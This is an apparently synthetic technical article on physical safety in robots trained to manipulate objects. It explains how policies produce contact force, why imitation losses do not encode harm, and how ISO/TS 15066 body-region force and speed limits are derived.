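# Physical safety in robots that learn to apply force

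## Learned manipulation, force and harm

Robotic manipulation means moving and changing objects by touch, such as by picking them up, plugging them in, wiping, pouring or folding. For decades engineers programmed each motion by hand, usually for a robot behind a fence. Researchers now increasingly train the motion, from recordings of people steering the robot or from trial and error with a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a function that turns the robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, sometimes touch) into its next actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, by Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, describes how this change affects safety. Operators could keep people out of the closed spaces where older robots worked, but robots built on large pretrained models are heading for homes, restaurants and hospitals, where people stand within reach and contact is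 often part of the job.

A robot applies force to whatever it touches. A trained policy can produce the right force for a task, either directly or through the motion it commands, without representing anything about how that force affects the object or person.

### From policy to motor

A typical robot arm has six or seven joints in a row, each with an electric motor, and a gripper or tool (the end effector) at the tip. Each motor supplies torque, a turning force about its joint. Tedrake (2020) explains in *Robotic Manipulation*, his MIT course notes, that a good motor's torque is proportional to the current through it. Software could set the force at the tip by setting the currents if this relation also held at the joints. But electric motors are most efficient at high speed, so builders put gears between motor and joint, often at a ratio of about 100:1. The gears multiply the torque a hundredfold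 but add friction, vibration and backlash (play between the teeth), which are hard to model, so the current doesn't reliably indicate the torque at the joint.

Most manufacturers avoid this problem by fitting a cheap, accurate angle sensor to each joint and controlling position. A few arms, such as the Kuka iiwa, which has strain gauges in its transmission, offer torque control, but they cost more.

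The software that does the regulating is the low-level controller. Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey that maps 53 papers on robots that learn with force or touch, call proportional-derivative (PD) control the most common and fundamental method. For each joint it computes

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) + Kd × (target velocity − actual velocity)

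The first term pulls the joint toward its target, and pulls harder the further away the joint is. The second damps the motion. Kp and Kd are gains, numbers that an engineer usually sets in advance.

The policy sends targets to this loop and runs far more slowly. In *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the policy outputs a target position and heading for the gripper 15 times a second. Software limits the move to 7.5 cm per step and calculates the seven joint angles that would put the gripper there. A servo running 1,000 times a second then turns the remaining angle errors into torques, so the motors get about 67 corrections for each policy output. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) uses the same two rates for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a network that processes images and text.

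In a hand-programmed routine, an engineer chooses the positions, the speeds and perhaps a force at which the arm must stop, and can point to the line of code that sets each one. This requires the engineer to know a lot about the task. Villani and De Schutter (2007), in *Force Control*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Robotics*, note that fitting two parts together by position alone requires placing them about ten times more accurately than the parts' own tolerance. A learned policy requires less of this knowledge because its behaviour comes from data and nobody has to specify it all analytically, but there is also no line of code that sets the force. The policies in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) wipe a board and insert a USB plug, and they output seven joint angles and no force values. *FORTH* (2026) observes that when grip strength emerges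 from the task reward, the force in the logs is "whatever the policy found sufficient".

### Force and its relatives

A newton (N) is roughly the weight of a small apple, and a two-litre bottle of water weighs about 20 N. Torque is force times distance from the pivot, measured in newton-metres (N·m). A one-kilogram bag half a metre from the shoulder puts a torque of about 5 N·m on the joint.

Most contacts push and twist at once, so roboticists combine the two into a wrench, which is six numbers giving the three forces and three torques acting at one point. Someone turning a stiff key pushes along the key and twists about it, while the other four numbers stay near zero.

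Pressure is force divided by the area over which it acts. A force of 20 newtons produces a pressure of 2,000 pascals through a flat, palm-sized pad of about 100 square centimetres, but 20 million pascals through the corner of a screwdriver with an area of one square millimetre. A force sensor in the robot's wrist would give the same reading in both cases.

Stiffness is the force needed to produce each unit of displacement. A kitchen scale that sinks one centimetre under a kilogram of flour has a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre (N/m). Compliance is the inverse, the displacement produced by each unit of force, and for that scale it is about a millimetre per newton.

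### How a position command becomes a force

In free space the arm reaches its target and the error shrinks to almost nothing. If a table is in the way, the error stays, and the controller goes on turning it into torque. Villani and De Schutter show that an arm under proportional control, once it has come to rest, acts on its surroundings as a spring stretched between the tip's actual position and its commanded one:

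force = stiffness × position error

If an arm has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and its target is 2 cm below the tabletop, it presses with 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 N, about the weight of two litres of water, though the command contained only a position. At 300 N/m, which *Compliance for Free* (2026) treats as a conventional fixed setting, the same 2 cm gives 6 N. At 2,000 N/m, the stiffness used in *Dreaming the Sound of Contact* (2026), it gives 40 N. The controller in that system deliberately moves the target deeper into the surface to press harder, so 10 N takes about 5 mm.

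The formula holds for an arm at rest. During an impact, the moving mass adds force, while a soft object gives way and reduces the error. Many position controllers also add a third term that sums the error over time (the "integral" in PID control), so the torque keeps rising as long as the obstacle stays in place. According to Villani and De Schutter, this build-up continues until the motors reach their limit or something breaks.

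The target's movement also affects the force. In *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026), the policy outputs velocities, which software adds up into a moving target. If the target advances at 5 cm per second while a wall holds the arm still, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m makes the force rise by 50 N every second. The system therefore caps both the stiffness and the error, which is the distance between the target and the arm. The steady force can't exceed the product of the two caps, whatever the policy outputs.

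Measurements on real robots support the spring picture, with complications. *Imp-ACT* (2026) compared stiffness settings on a wiping task and recorded a mean peak force of 94.4 N with high stiffness and 45 N with low. With low stiffness, the robot took 25.6 seconds instead of 16.9 and once failed to pick up its tool, possibly because a soft arm tracks its target less accurately. *PAKT* (2026) tested what happens when force is checked only as often as a policy runs. The arm moved toward a hard surface and was supposed to stop once the force exceeded 10 N, which was checked ten times a second. The force peaked at 22.5 N with one controller and 33.9 N with another, because force against a hard surface can rise sharply between checks.

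### What counts as a model of harm

A model of harm is any internal representation that lets a robot distinguish a damaging contact from a harmless one when both produce the same force reading. For example, a wrist sensor could read 20 N when the gripper is pressing on a tabletop or when it is pressing a child's finger against the tabletop.

A robot doesn't need feelings or language to distinguish contacts that cause damage from contacts that don't. A table of breaking forces, joined to a camera that recognises the objects in the table, would be enough. A rule to stop at 20 N everywhere would not qualify, even if it worked well, because it treats fragile and sturdy objects alike. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for household robots, makes the distinction with a simple rule. Each part of a simulated object has its own threshold, and damage accumulates in proportion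 to the load above it. A load of 20 does nothing to a part with a threshold of 30 but damages a part with a threshold of 5 on every time step.

Definitions of harm often require more than physical damage. On the counterfactual account, as stated in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formalises the idea with causal models and argues that any definition based only on what actually happened must violate basic intuitions in some cases. For example, a robot that yanks someone clear of a falling shelf may leave the same bruise as a robot that grabs clumsily, but only the second leaves the person worse off. A table of breaking forces can't distinguish these cases. A definition based on physical damage is enough for a crushed egg or a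 trapped finger, where no contact at all would plainly have been better.

### Measurement, prediction and a reason

A robot may cause damage because it lacks a measurement of the force, a prediction of the force's effect, or a reason to avoid that effect. Having one of these does not guarantee having the others.

A robot arm with only angle sensors cannot measure force directly. With a force sensor, it can measure its force on an egg to a tenth of a newton and still crush the egg. To predict whether the egg will break, the robot must be able to infer the outcome from the force reading and the camera images.

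A robot can use a correct prediction to help people or to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with two small humanoid robots, one of them standing in for a human who had to choose between two buttons. The assistant robot knew which button was right. About once a second it predicted where each of its five possible actions would leave both parties, scored the outcomes, and took the action with the best score. When the score was the human's outcome, the assistant pointed out the right button. The researchers then changed one line of code so that the score was the robot's own outcome, and it went for the reward itself. When they instead used the human's outcome multiplied by minus one, it steered the human stand-in to the wrong button. The prediction code was the same in every case. The only harm was a lost game and there was no physical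 contact, so the experiment is not evidence about contact forces, but the point is general, and a model that can predict a broken finger could be used to avoid the injury or to cause it.

Ordinary training seldom rewards a robot for avoiding damage. Balaji and colleagues point out that manipulation benchmarks typically define success as reaching the goal, so a policy that breaks a glass on the way scores as well as one that doesn't.

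These three distinctions organise what follows because the proposed remedies divide along them. Touch sensing supplies measurements. World models supply predictions by forecasting the result of an action. Vision-language models also supply predictions, in a looser sense, when someone asks them whether a contact is acceptable. Damage signals and artificial pain are attempts to supply a reason.

### Harm to what, and at whose request

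ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the guide for committees that write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so a broken cup and a broken wrist both count. Harm to people, damage to objects and damage to the robot still need separate treatment, because protecting one does little for the others. A wine glass can shatter under a squeeze that a person would hardly feel, and a load well within what a gearbox tolerates can break a finger. A paper cup survives a fall better than it survives squeezing, which is why *OopsieVerse* weights sudden and sustained loads separately. A designer can look up an object's material limits or test it to destruction, but people move, and their limits differ from one part of the body to another.

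A second division concerns intent. Kojima and colleagues distinguish malicious use from unintentional physical damage and study only the latter. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* likewise separates accidents from harmful goals, whether an attacker instils those goals or they arise because the system's aims don't match people's. Accidental harm is the main concern here, and most of it begins with a harmless instruction. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Refusing bad requests, as developers have trained chatbots to do, wouldn't prevent that accident. A cap on contact force wouldn't either, since the water causes the injury. For blows and squeezes, though, a cap works the same way whether the cause is a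 bad request or a poor camera angle.

Designers must decide which of the missing pieces a robot needs and which they can replace with limits that require no understanding. Standards bodies tend to favor limits. The ISO/IEC guide puts inherently safe design ahead of guards and instructions to users, because measures built into a product are likely to keep working, while guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. A light, weak, padded arm is gentler on fingers even if the robot has no representation of them. But a single limit has to suit everything within reach. In the *Imp-ACT* wiping trials, even the low-stiffness robot had a mean contact force of 24 N, so a 20 N cap would have interfered with the wiping, and even that much force might be too much for a wine glass.

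## How a trained policy comes to choose a force

Most trained policies output positions, and the resulting force depends on the controller and on what the arm touches. Some newer policies also use an explicit force target. Others learn by trial and error in simulation, with a penalty for pressing too hard. The amount of force may therefore come from a human demonstration, a researcher's list of settings, or a search for whatever makes the task succeed.

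### Positions that carry a force

*π0* (2024) introduced a VLA that many later systems build on. The model takes in two or three camera images, a written command and the robot's joint angles, and outputs an action chunk, a block of the next 50 actions. Each action is a list of up to 18 numbers that move the arms, grippers, base and torso. None of the inputs or outputs is a force. A later model in the series, *π\*0.6* (2025), outputs joint angles and gripper commands for 50 steps a second, again without forces.

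Force still enters the training data through the way people record demonstrations. An operator often holds a "leader" arm while the robot, the "follower", copies its posture. *LocoPilot* (2026) couples the two with the same kind of PD law that drives an ordinary position-controlled arm. When the operator picks up a cup, the follower's gripper stops at the cup's wall, but the leader's gripper keeps closing as the operator squeezes. *PAPRLE (Plug-And-Play Robotic Limb Environment)* (2025) uses the gap between the two grippers' positions to push back on the operator's hand. If the recording stores the leader's position as the action, it records the squeeze as a target a few millimetres inside the cup.

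A policy that copies the target position also reproduces the force, but only under the same conditions. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 4 mm inside the wall of a cup squeezes it with 4 N. If the cup's wall is 2 mm further out, the same target gives 6 N. The force depends on the operator, the engineer who set the gains and the shape of the cup, but it is not part of the policy's output.

In trials reported in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, a policy with no force input erased a whiteboard in all 40 attempts, largely because a compliant controller kept the eraser against the surface.

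### What the imitation objective measures

Policies in the *π0* family learn by flow matching, a method for turning random noise into samples that resemble the training data. *ScaleVLA* (2026) gives a clear version. Take a demonstrated action chunk A, which is a grid of numbers with one row per time step. Draw a grid of random noise ε of the same size, and a number τ between 0 and 1. Then blend the two:

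B = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × A

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. As τ rises, B moves from one to the other in a straight line, with constant velocity A − ε. The network v receives the blend, the value of τ and the robot's observation o, and it has to predict that velocity. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = average of ‖ v(B, τ, o) − (A − ε) ‖²

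The squared double bars mean the software squares the error in each number and adds the results. The average is over all demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ.

The robot generates each new chunk by starting from fresh noise and following the predicted velocity for a few steps, ten in *π0* and four in *ScaleVLA*. The chunk resembles what demonstrators did when the cameras showed something similar. Starting from noise is useful because people solve the same problem in different ways. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average action will steer the robot into the obstacle, whereas flow matching can reproduce either path.

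The loss is computed from demonstrated actions, observations and random numbers, and it has no term for what happened to the object. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) points out that this loss supervises only the actions, so it shapes the network's internal picture of the scene only indirectly. The paper adds a second loss to encourage that picture to retain information about the task. A network may need a similar loss to retain information about damage.

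### One target, three surfaces

Suppose a policy outputs a single number f, the force in newtons with which a robot presses, and its loss is (f − 20)², where 20 N is the target. The robot presses with exactly 20 N on a steel plate, a ripe tomato, and a fingertip trapped against the edge of a table.

The loss is zero in all three cases, even though the plate is unmarked, the tomato may split, and the edge concentrates the force on a small area of the finger. The slope of the loss, 2 × (f − 20), is also zero, so training makes no correction.

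The error also depends only on how far the output is from the demonstrated force, whatever the arm is touching. If the demonstrated force is 20 N, outputs of 15 N and 25 N both have a squared error of 25, even though for a finger 15 N is better than the target and 25 N is worse. The same is true of flow matching when the 20 N is one of the numbers in A.

Different training data would change the force the policy chooses. If demonstrators pressed tomatoes with 3 N, an output of 20 N in front of a tomato would have a squared error of 17² = 289, and the policy could learn to associate the look of a tomato with 3 N. This approach wouldn't protect a trapped finger, since nobody is likely to record demonstrations of pressing on one.

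The other remedy is to add a term to the loss. Suppose someone decides that the tomato tolerates 5 N, keeps the 20 N target, and adds a penalty of λ × (f − 5)² for any force above 5 N. The best output is then (20 + 5λ) / (1 + λ), which is 12.5 N when λ = 1 and 6.5 N when λ = 9. Because the loss still penalizes departures from 20 N, the best output stays above 5 N for every finite λ. Someone also has to specify the tolerated force for each object.

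### Policies that output a force

*ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026) argues that position commands alone give too little control over contact, because the resulting force depends on unknown properties of the surroundings. The system uses hybrid force-position control, which classically regulates force along some directions and position along others. An arm wiping a board can then press into it with a set force while following a path across it.

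Operators steered a seven-joint arm through a leader device that pushed back on their hands, while a sensor at the end effector recorded forces and torques 300 times a second. They recorded 1,000 demonstrations of five tasks: pressing a bottle, wiping a vase, wiping a board, retrieving a plate from a sandbox and assembling gears. The researchers used the video and changes in the force signal to divide each task into three to five subtasks.

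1. A vision-language model receives the camera images, the instruction and a "force prompt", a piece of text that gives the current subtask and its physical context.
2. An encoder combines the arm's pose and measured wrench with the model's output. A copy of the force reading bypasses this stage so that the policy can react quickly.
3. A gating network weights three small networks, one each for vision, robot state and force. Vision can dominate while the arm moves freely, and force can take over once it touches something.
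4. A flow-matching stage produces a change in pose, a target wrench and a progress score.
5. When the progress score crosses a threshold, the force prompt advances to the next subtask.

Over 20 trials per task, ForceVLA2 succeeded 66% of the time on average, compared with 35% for its predecessor ForceVLA, which takes force as an input but doesn't output it, 31% for π0.5 and 18% for π0. The widest gap was in gear assembly, where ForceVLA2 succeeded 70% of the time and the next best policy 20%. ForceVLA2 failed 13 of 20 attempts at the buried-plate task. Appending the force reading to π0's input gave 17%, no improvement over π0 alone. The way force enters the network therefore matters a great deal, and the comparison doesn't show that the force output accounts for the whole gain.

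The target wrench in this system is a prediction of the force that the demonstrators would have applied at that moment. Li and colleagues scored task success but not damage, so the success rates don't distinguish a gentle wipe from one that scratched the vase. They report that competing policies overloaded the arm while pressing and wiping, but that concerns the robot's limits rather than damage to the object.

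### A force target drawn on a picture

*VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) puts the force target in the policy's input. It uses a robot hand with several fingers, where a list of force values doesn't show which value belongs to which visible fingertip.

Before the robot runs, the researchers write down a desired force for each finger in each subtask. They pick one demonstration and find the frame in which the measured forces are closest to those values. Software removes everything from that frame except the hand and the object. It then uses a simulated copy of the hand to locate the fingertips, draws a coloured arrow at each one, with longer arrows for larger forces, and saves the picture.

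During a trial, the user selects the subtask, and software retrieves the matching picture of the requested force. The software also draws arrows on the live wrist-camera image to show the current measured forces. An attention layer in the network relates features of one image to features of the other. The policy builds on π0.5 and trains with the same flow-matching loss. It outputs changes in twelve joint angles, six for the arm and six for the hand.

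For an egg, Lee and Lim set the grip force to 0.12, 0.4 or 1.0 N per finger, measured at the hand's actuators. They chose the lowest setting so that the egg would slip and the highest so that it would break. On a rigid object, 1.0 N was the medium setting for the index and middle fingers. The demonstrations contained equal shares of low, medium and high force. The training data therefore included grips meant to crush the egg, and the loss rewarded the policy for reproducing them.

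Lee and Lim compared VisForce with two versions that received the desired force as text. All three ran 20 trials per task, with the egg and the toothpaste tube at the medium setting.

| Task | VisForce | Current force drawn, target in text | Current force as numbers, target in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an egg | 70% | 40% | 35% |
| Lift a toothpaste tube | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Insert a cup, pour from a bottle | 70% | 65% | 20% |
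| Move bread with tongs | 55% | 20% | 5% |
| Upright a peg and insert it | 40% | 20% | 5% |

The difference between 70% and 65% on the pouring task is a single trial. The advantage is clearer on the tongs task, where the required force changes repeatedly.

A lift succeeded if the object neither slipped nor fell and, for the egg and the toothpaste only, the grip didn't damage or deform it. A dropped egg and a crushed egg therefore lowered the score equally, and the 30% failure rate doesn't show how many eggs broke. The researchers chose 0.4 N as the suitable grip, and the policy reached it. Nothing in its training would have prevented it from using 1.0 N if it had been given the picture for that force.

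### A penalty for pressing too hard

Force can also enter through a reward. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained policies to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts when the robot knew a part's position only to within 5 mm and had to feel its way. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward, and ran it entirely in simulation. The reward rose as the parts came together, and it included this penalty:

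penalty = −β × max(0, ‖F‖ − F_th)

‖F‖ is the size of the contact force and F_th is a threshold below which there is no penalty. For the peg, β was 0.2, so exceeding the threshold by 5 N reduced the reward by one point at every time step. The researchers varied the threshold between 5 and 10 N during training and gave it to the policy as an input, which lets a user change it later without retraining. They also varied the controller's stiffness but left it out of the input, so the policy had to adjust its movements to the measured forces.

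In 45 trials per task on a real robot, the policies succeeded 84% of the time with pegs, 98% with gears and 69% with nuts. Their peak forces averaged between 12.8 and 15.1 N, higher than any threshold used in training. The penalty discourages excess force but doesn't prevent it. A comparison policy with neither force sensing nor the penalty peaked at 17 to 18 N and succeeded less often. Lower controller stiffness also reduced the force. At the low end of the stiffness range, a policy trained without the penalty peaked at only 11 to 12 N, but its success rate fell to 64% with pegs and 82% with gears.

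The threshold can come from the user, a part's datasheet or an automatic search. The search starts at 7.5 N and adds 5 N after every attempt in which the policy doesn't predict success. Inserting a snap-fit buckle that needed 15 N usually succeeded on the third attempt, at a threshold of 17.5 N. The search doesn't take into account why an attempt failed, so if a finger kept the buckle from closing, it would raise the threshold just as it does for a stiff clip.

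Noseworthy and colleagues introduced the threshold to prevent slipping and damage, but they measured success, time and force rather than damage itself. They also found that a single threshold works poorly for a task like the buckle, because the robot should press lightly until the parts line up and then press hard. More recent work applies the approach to large pretrained policies. For example, *ForceRFT* (2026) uses force-guided reinforcement learning to refine a VLA's actions.

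### Why low loss is no evidence of a model of harm

The argument that imitation gives a policy no model of harm has four premises.

1. The imitation loss compares the policy's actions with the demonstrated ones and measures nothing else.
2. Harm depends on what the robot touches and where, as well as on the force, so equal actions can have unequal effects.
3. The training data contain no label for harm. Li and colleagues recorded images, poses, forces and prompts. Lee and Lim added desired forces, some of which they had chosen to break the egg.
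4. Two policies that output the same actions on the training data therefore receive the same loss, even if one of them represents damage and the other doesn't.

A low loss, or a high success rate on tasks like these, is therefore no evidence that a policy has a model of harm. The policy could still have one, because a representation of fragility would reduce the loss if it helped the network predict how hard people press, and a VLA may inherit something of the kind from the images and text its vision-language model was trained on.

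But any cue that accompanies light pressing in the training data would reduce the loss equally well. A policy could learn to press lightly on white oval objects and handle every egg in the training data correctly. It would then be just as gentle with a stone egg, which is harmless, but it might press a quail's egg hard enough to break it. Only a test with objects whose appearance doesn't match their strength could distinguish this policy from one that represents fragility. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lee and Lim ran such a test.

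Reinforcement learning with a force penalty trains a policy to press less hard, regardless of how people did the task. FORGE's penalty depends only on the measured force and the threshold, so exceeding the threshold by 5 N on a gear brings the same penalty as it would on a finger. The policy therefore learns to avoid force, which is a rough substitute for avoiding damage.

### What a policy inherits from careful people

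The best objection to the argument is that people who demonstrate tasks are usually careful. They slow down before contact, hold eggs lightly and stop when something feels wrong. A policy that imitates them should do the same, whether or not it represents the reasons for it.

Researchers often help demonstrators to be careful. The leader arm in *FACTR* (2025) relays external forces to the operator, who can feel the shape and limits of what the robot is touching. ForceVLA2's demonstrators also had force feedback. The forces they recorded were clustered near zero when they probed for the buried plate and spread more widely when they assembled gears. A policy can learn from these data to use different forces for different tasks.

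In situations like the demonstrations, copying the force people used may be all a robot needs. A policy that wipes the same kind of vase with the force a careful person used will leave the vase intact. A model of harm would add little, and a poor one might make the robot worse at wiping.

New objects are harder because the policy has to choose a force for something no demonstrator handled. It may generalise well from similar objects, but the training loss did not measure whether it relied on the right kind of similarity.

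Misalignment causes trouble even with familiar objects. When Li and colleagues rotated the vase during wiping, the other VLAs kept to their original path and often overloaded the arm. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* likewise describes policies that failed to detect a key's hard stop and kept pushing. A person would have felt the resistance and changed course. ForceVLA2 slid along the turned vase, so measuring and commanding force can help a policy act with a demonstrator's care in some situations that differ from the training data.

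Much of the care people take consists of such reactions, but successful demonstrations rarely call for them. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) notes that detailed contact data from failures and near misses are scarce. It excludes imitation learning on the grounds that its main aim is to replicate behaviour, not to manage safety.

Copying recorded commands can leave out part of what made a demonstration work. *Impedance Cloning* (2026) gives an example that concerns stability rather than caution. During a demonstration, the operator's arm steadies the leader device by holding it. When the robot runs alone, the unheld leader vibrates unless something else supplies the damping.

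The hardest case is a person getting in the way, for example by putting a hand between the eraser and the board. Almost any demonstrator would stop, but unless the demonstrations include stopping for a hand, the training data don't determine what the policy should do. It might hesitate because the image differs from those it was trained on, or it might keep wiping. If it keeps wiping with position commands and a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a hand 2.5 cm thick can add up to 25 N to the force the eraser was already applying. A policy with a working force target would avoid most of that increase, but it would still press on the hand as hard as it had pressed on the board.

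## When a contact force injures a person

ISO/TS 15066 is the main source of limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person. The International Organization for Standardization published this specification in 2016 for industrial robots working beside people. It gives a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body, and a formula that converts them into a maximum speed. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, a standard for installing industrial robots, repeats these limits unchanged in its Annex M, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind the limits.

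### Why 20 N can be harmless or harmful

Skin tolerates less force when the force acts on a smaller area. A contact therefore has to respect both limits:

permitted force = the smaller of (pressure limit × contact area) and (force limit)

*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), the final report on a series of pain tests at the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg, lists a pressure limit and a force limit for 29 points on the body. For the back of the non-dominant hand, one of its tables gives 190 N per square centimetre and 140 N. The pressure limit is the stricter of the two when the contact area is smaller than 140 / 190 = 0.74 square centimetres. A palm-sized pad may therefore press on that hand with 140 N, but a screw head of 0.1 square centimetres may press with only 19 N. A reading of 20 N is far below the limit for the pad but just above the limit for the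 screw head.

The risk of injury also depends on how long the contact lasts. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes transient contact, an impact lasting less than half a second, from quasi-static contact, which is sustained pressing or squeezing. Behrens and Pliske tested both with a soft, blunt probe. On the back of the non-dominant hand, their limit was 140 N for sustained pressure and 250 N for an impact. The corresponding limits were 170 N and 450 N for the pad of the dominant forefinger, but only 50 N and 70 N for the jaw muscle.

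The sustained limit varied widely by body part, from 50 N on the jaw muscle and the base of the neck to 190 N on the palm of the dominant hand. Pain thresholds also differed between people, ranging from 46 N to 584 N in the impact tests on the back of the non-dominant hand.

Finally, injury also depends on whether the body part can move. A free hand recoils when a robot hits it, so the tissue absorbs only part of the robot's energy. In constrained contact, also called clamping, something such as a tabletop holds the hand in place and the tissue absorbs all of the energy.

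### Where the limits come from

Many of the limits rest on a German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) study at the University of Mainz, which measured the onset of pain under sustained pressure at 29 points on the body in 100 healthy adults. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) reported the study in full in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a jig held each point rigidly while the volunteer sat or stood.

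Behrens and Pliske later used the same machine, an algometer. They explain that a supervisor turns a hand crank to push a rod against the skin while a sensor records the force. When the pressure begins to hurt, the volunteer presses a handheld switch that makes the rod spring back. In the Magdeburg tests, the volunteers also wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles in advance.

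The limit for each point is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds. About three quarters of the measurements lie below it, so most people in the sample would feel at least slight pain from a contact at the limit.

The Mainz study supplied pressure limits for sustained contact, but *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary because they come from unverified data in a literature survey.

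For short impacts, the specification doubles the sustained limits, except at the skull, forehead and face, where it allows no increase. Zanella and colleagues describe the factor as "at least" two and consistent with earlier experiments. The Magdeburg group measured the factor by swinging a pendulum into volunteers, a little faster each time, until they said "stop". With the blunt probe, the ratio of the impact limit to the sustained limit ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant forefinger. It was below two at 18 of the 29 points, one of which the researchers had to estimate. Doubling therefore suits fingers and palms but seems to set the limit too high for much of the trunk and arms.

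The Magdeburg results also cast doubt on some of the sustained limits. ISO/TS 15066 allows 110 N on the abdomen, whereas Behrens and Pliske arrived at 60 N. On the palm of the non-dominant hand, the Mainz pressure limit is 260 N per square centimetre, but tests on a control group of 11 people in Magdeburg gave 70. The sample was small, but a difference of almost a factor of four is unlikely to be due to chance. The forces at which the two groups felt pain were much closer, which suggests that the teams processed their pressure measurements differently. Behrens and Pliske conclude that the Mainz pressure limits don't represent actual pain thresholds, and they note that a 2019 South Korean study agreed with their results.

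### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit for the robot with a simple model of a collision, in which two masses meet with a spring between them. One mass is the robot's effective mass m_R, the mass that the arm presents at the point of contact in the direction of impact. The other is the effective mass m_H of the body part. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues give the derivation in detail.

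1. The robot approaches at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed, which is its point of greatest compression. Conservation of momentum gives that common speed as v × m_R / (m_R + m_H).

2. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference is ½ μ v², where μ is the reduced mass:

μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

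3. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k.

4. Setting ½ μ v² equal to F² / 2k and inserting the largest permitted force gives the largest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μ × k)

Force peaks when compression is greatest, so this result holds whether the two bodies then bounce apart or stay together. ISO/TS 15066 assumes they don't bounce, but Zanella and colleagues show that the same limit follows without that assumption.

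For a hand, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values: a force of 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The 140 N is the limit for sustained contact, so the limit for a short impact is 280 N. With a robot of 4 kg effective mass, the reduced mass is

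μ = (4 × 0.6) / (4 + 0.6) = 0.52 kg

and the speed limit for a hand that is free to move is

v_max = 280 / √(0.52 × 75,000) = 1.4 m/s

At that speed the robot has 4 joules of kinetic energy, but only 13% of it, about half a joule, goes into compressing the hand. The robot keeps most of the rest, and the hand carries some away as it recoils.

If the hand is trapped, it behaves like an infinitely heavy object and the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 4 kg. Squeezing may also continue after the impact, so the sustained limit of 140 N applies:

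v_max = 140 / √(4 × 75,000) = 0.26 m/s

Trapping the hand therefore lowers the speed limit by a factor of 5.5. If a robot moving at 1.4 m/s hit a hand lying against a table, the formula would give a peak force of 775 N. This figure illustrates how much the table matters, although real tissue would stop behaving like a simple spring before reaching that force.

The same calculation gives very different speeds for other parts of the body. The first three columns of numbers below are the specification's values, as Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce them. The last two come from applying the formula to the 4 kg robot, using the doubled force limit for free body parts other than the head.

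| Body region | Sustained force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit, free (m/s) | Speed limit, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.40 |
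| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.26 |

Although the chest and the hand have the same force limit, a robot may hit a free hand faster than it may hit the chest, because the hand is light and moves away on impact. It must approach a trapped hand more slowly than a trapped chest, because the hand is three times as stiff. A thigh is treated as weighing 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull a leg back from an impact.

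These limits also assume that the robot's surface is blunt. Zanella and colleagues state that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, which is true as long as pressure is the binding limit. On the curve that Behrens and Pliske describe, a larger area no longer raises the permitted speed once force becomes the binding limit.

### How heavy is the arm?

The formula uses the robot's effective mass, which ISO/TS 15066 suggests approximating as the payload plus half the total mass of the moving parts. For the Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm common in research, Zanella and colleagues put this value at 5.5 kg with an empty flange.

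The actual figure depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. An arm stretched out straight can hardly yield along its own length, so it hits harder in that direction than it does sideways. Engineers can calculate this reflected mass from a model of the arm:

reflected mass = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

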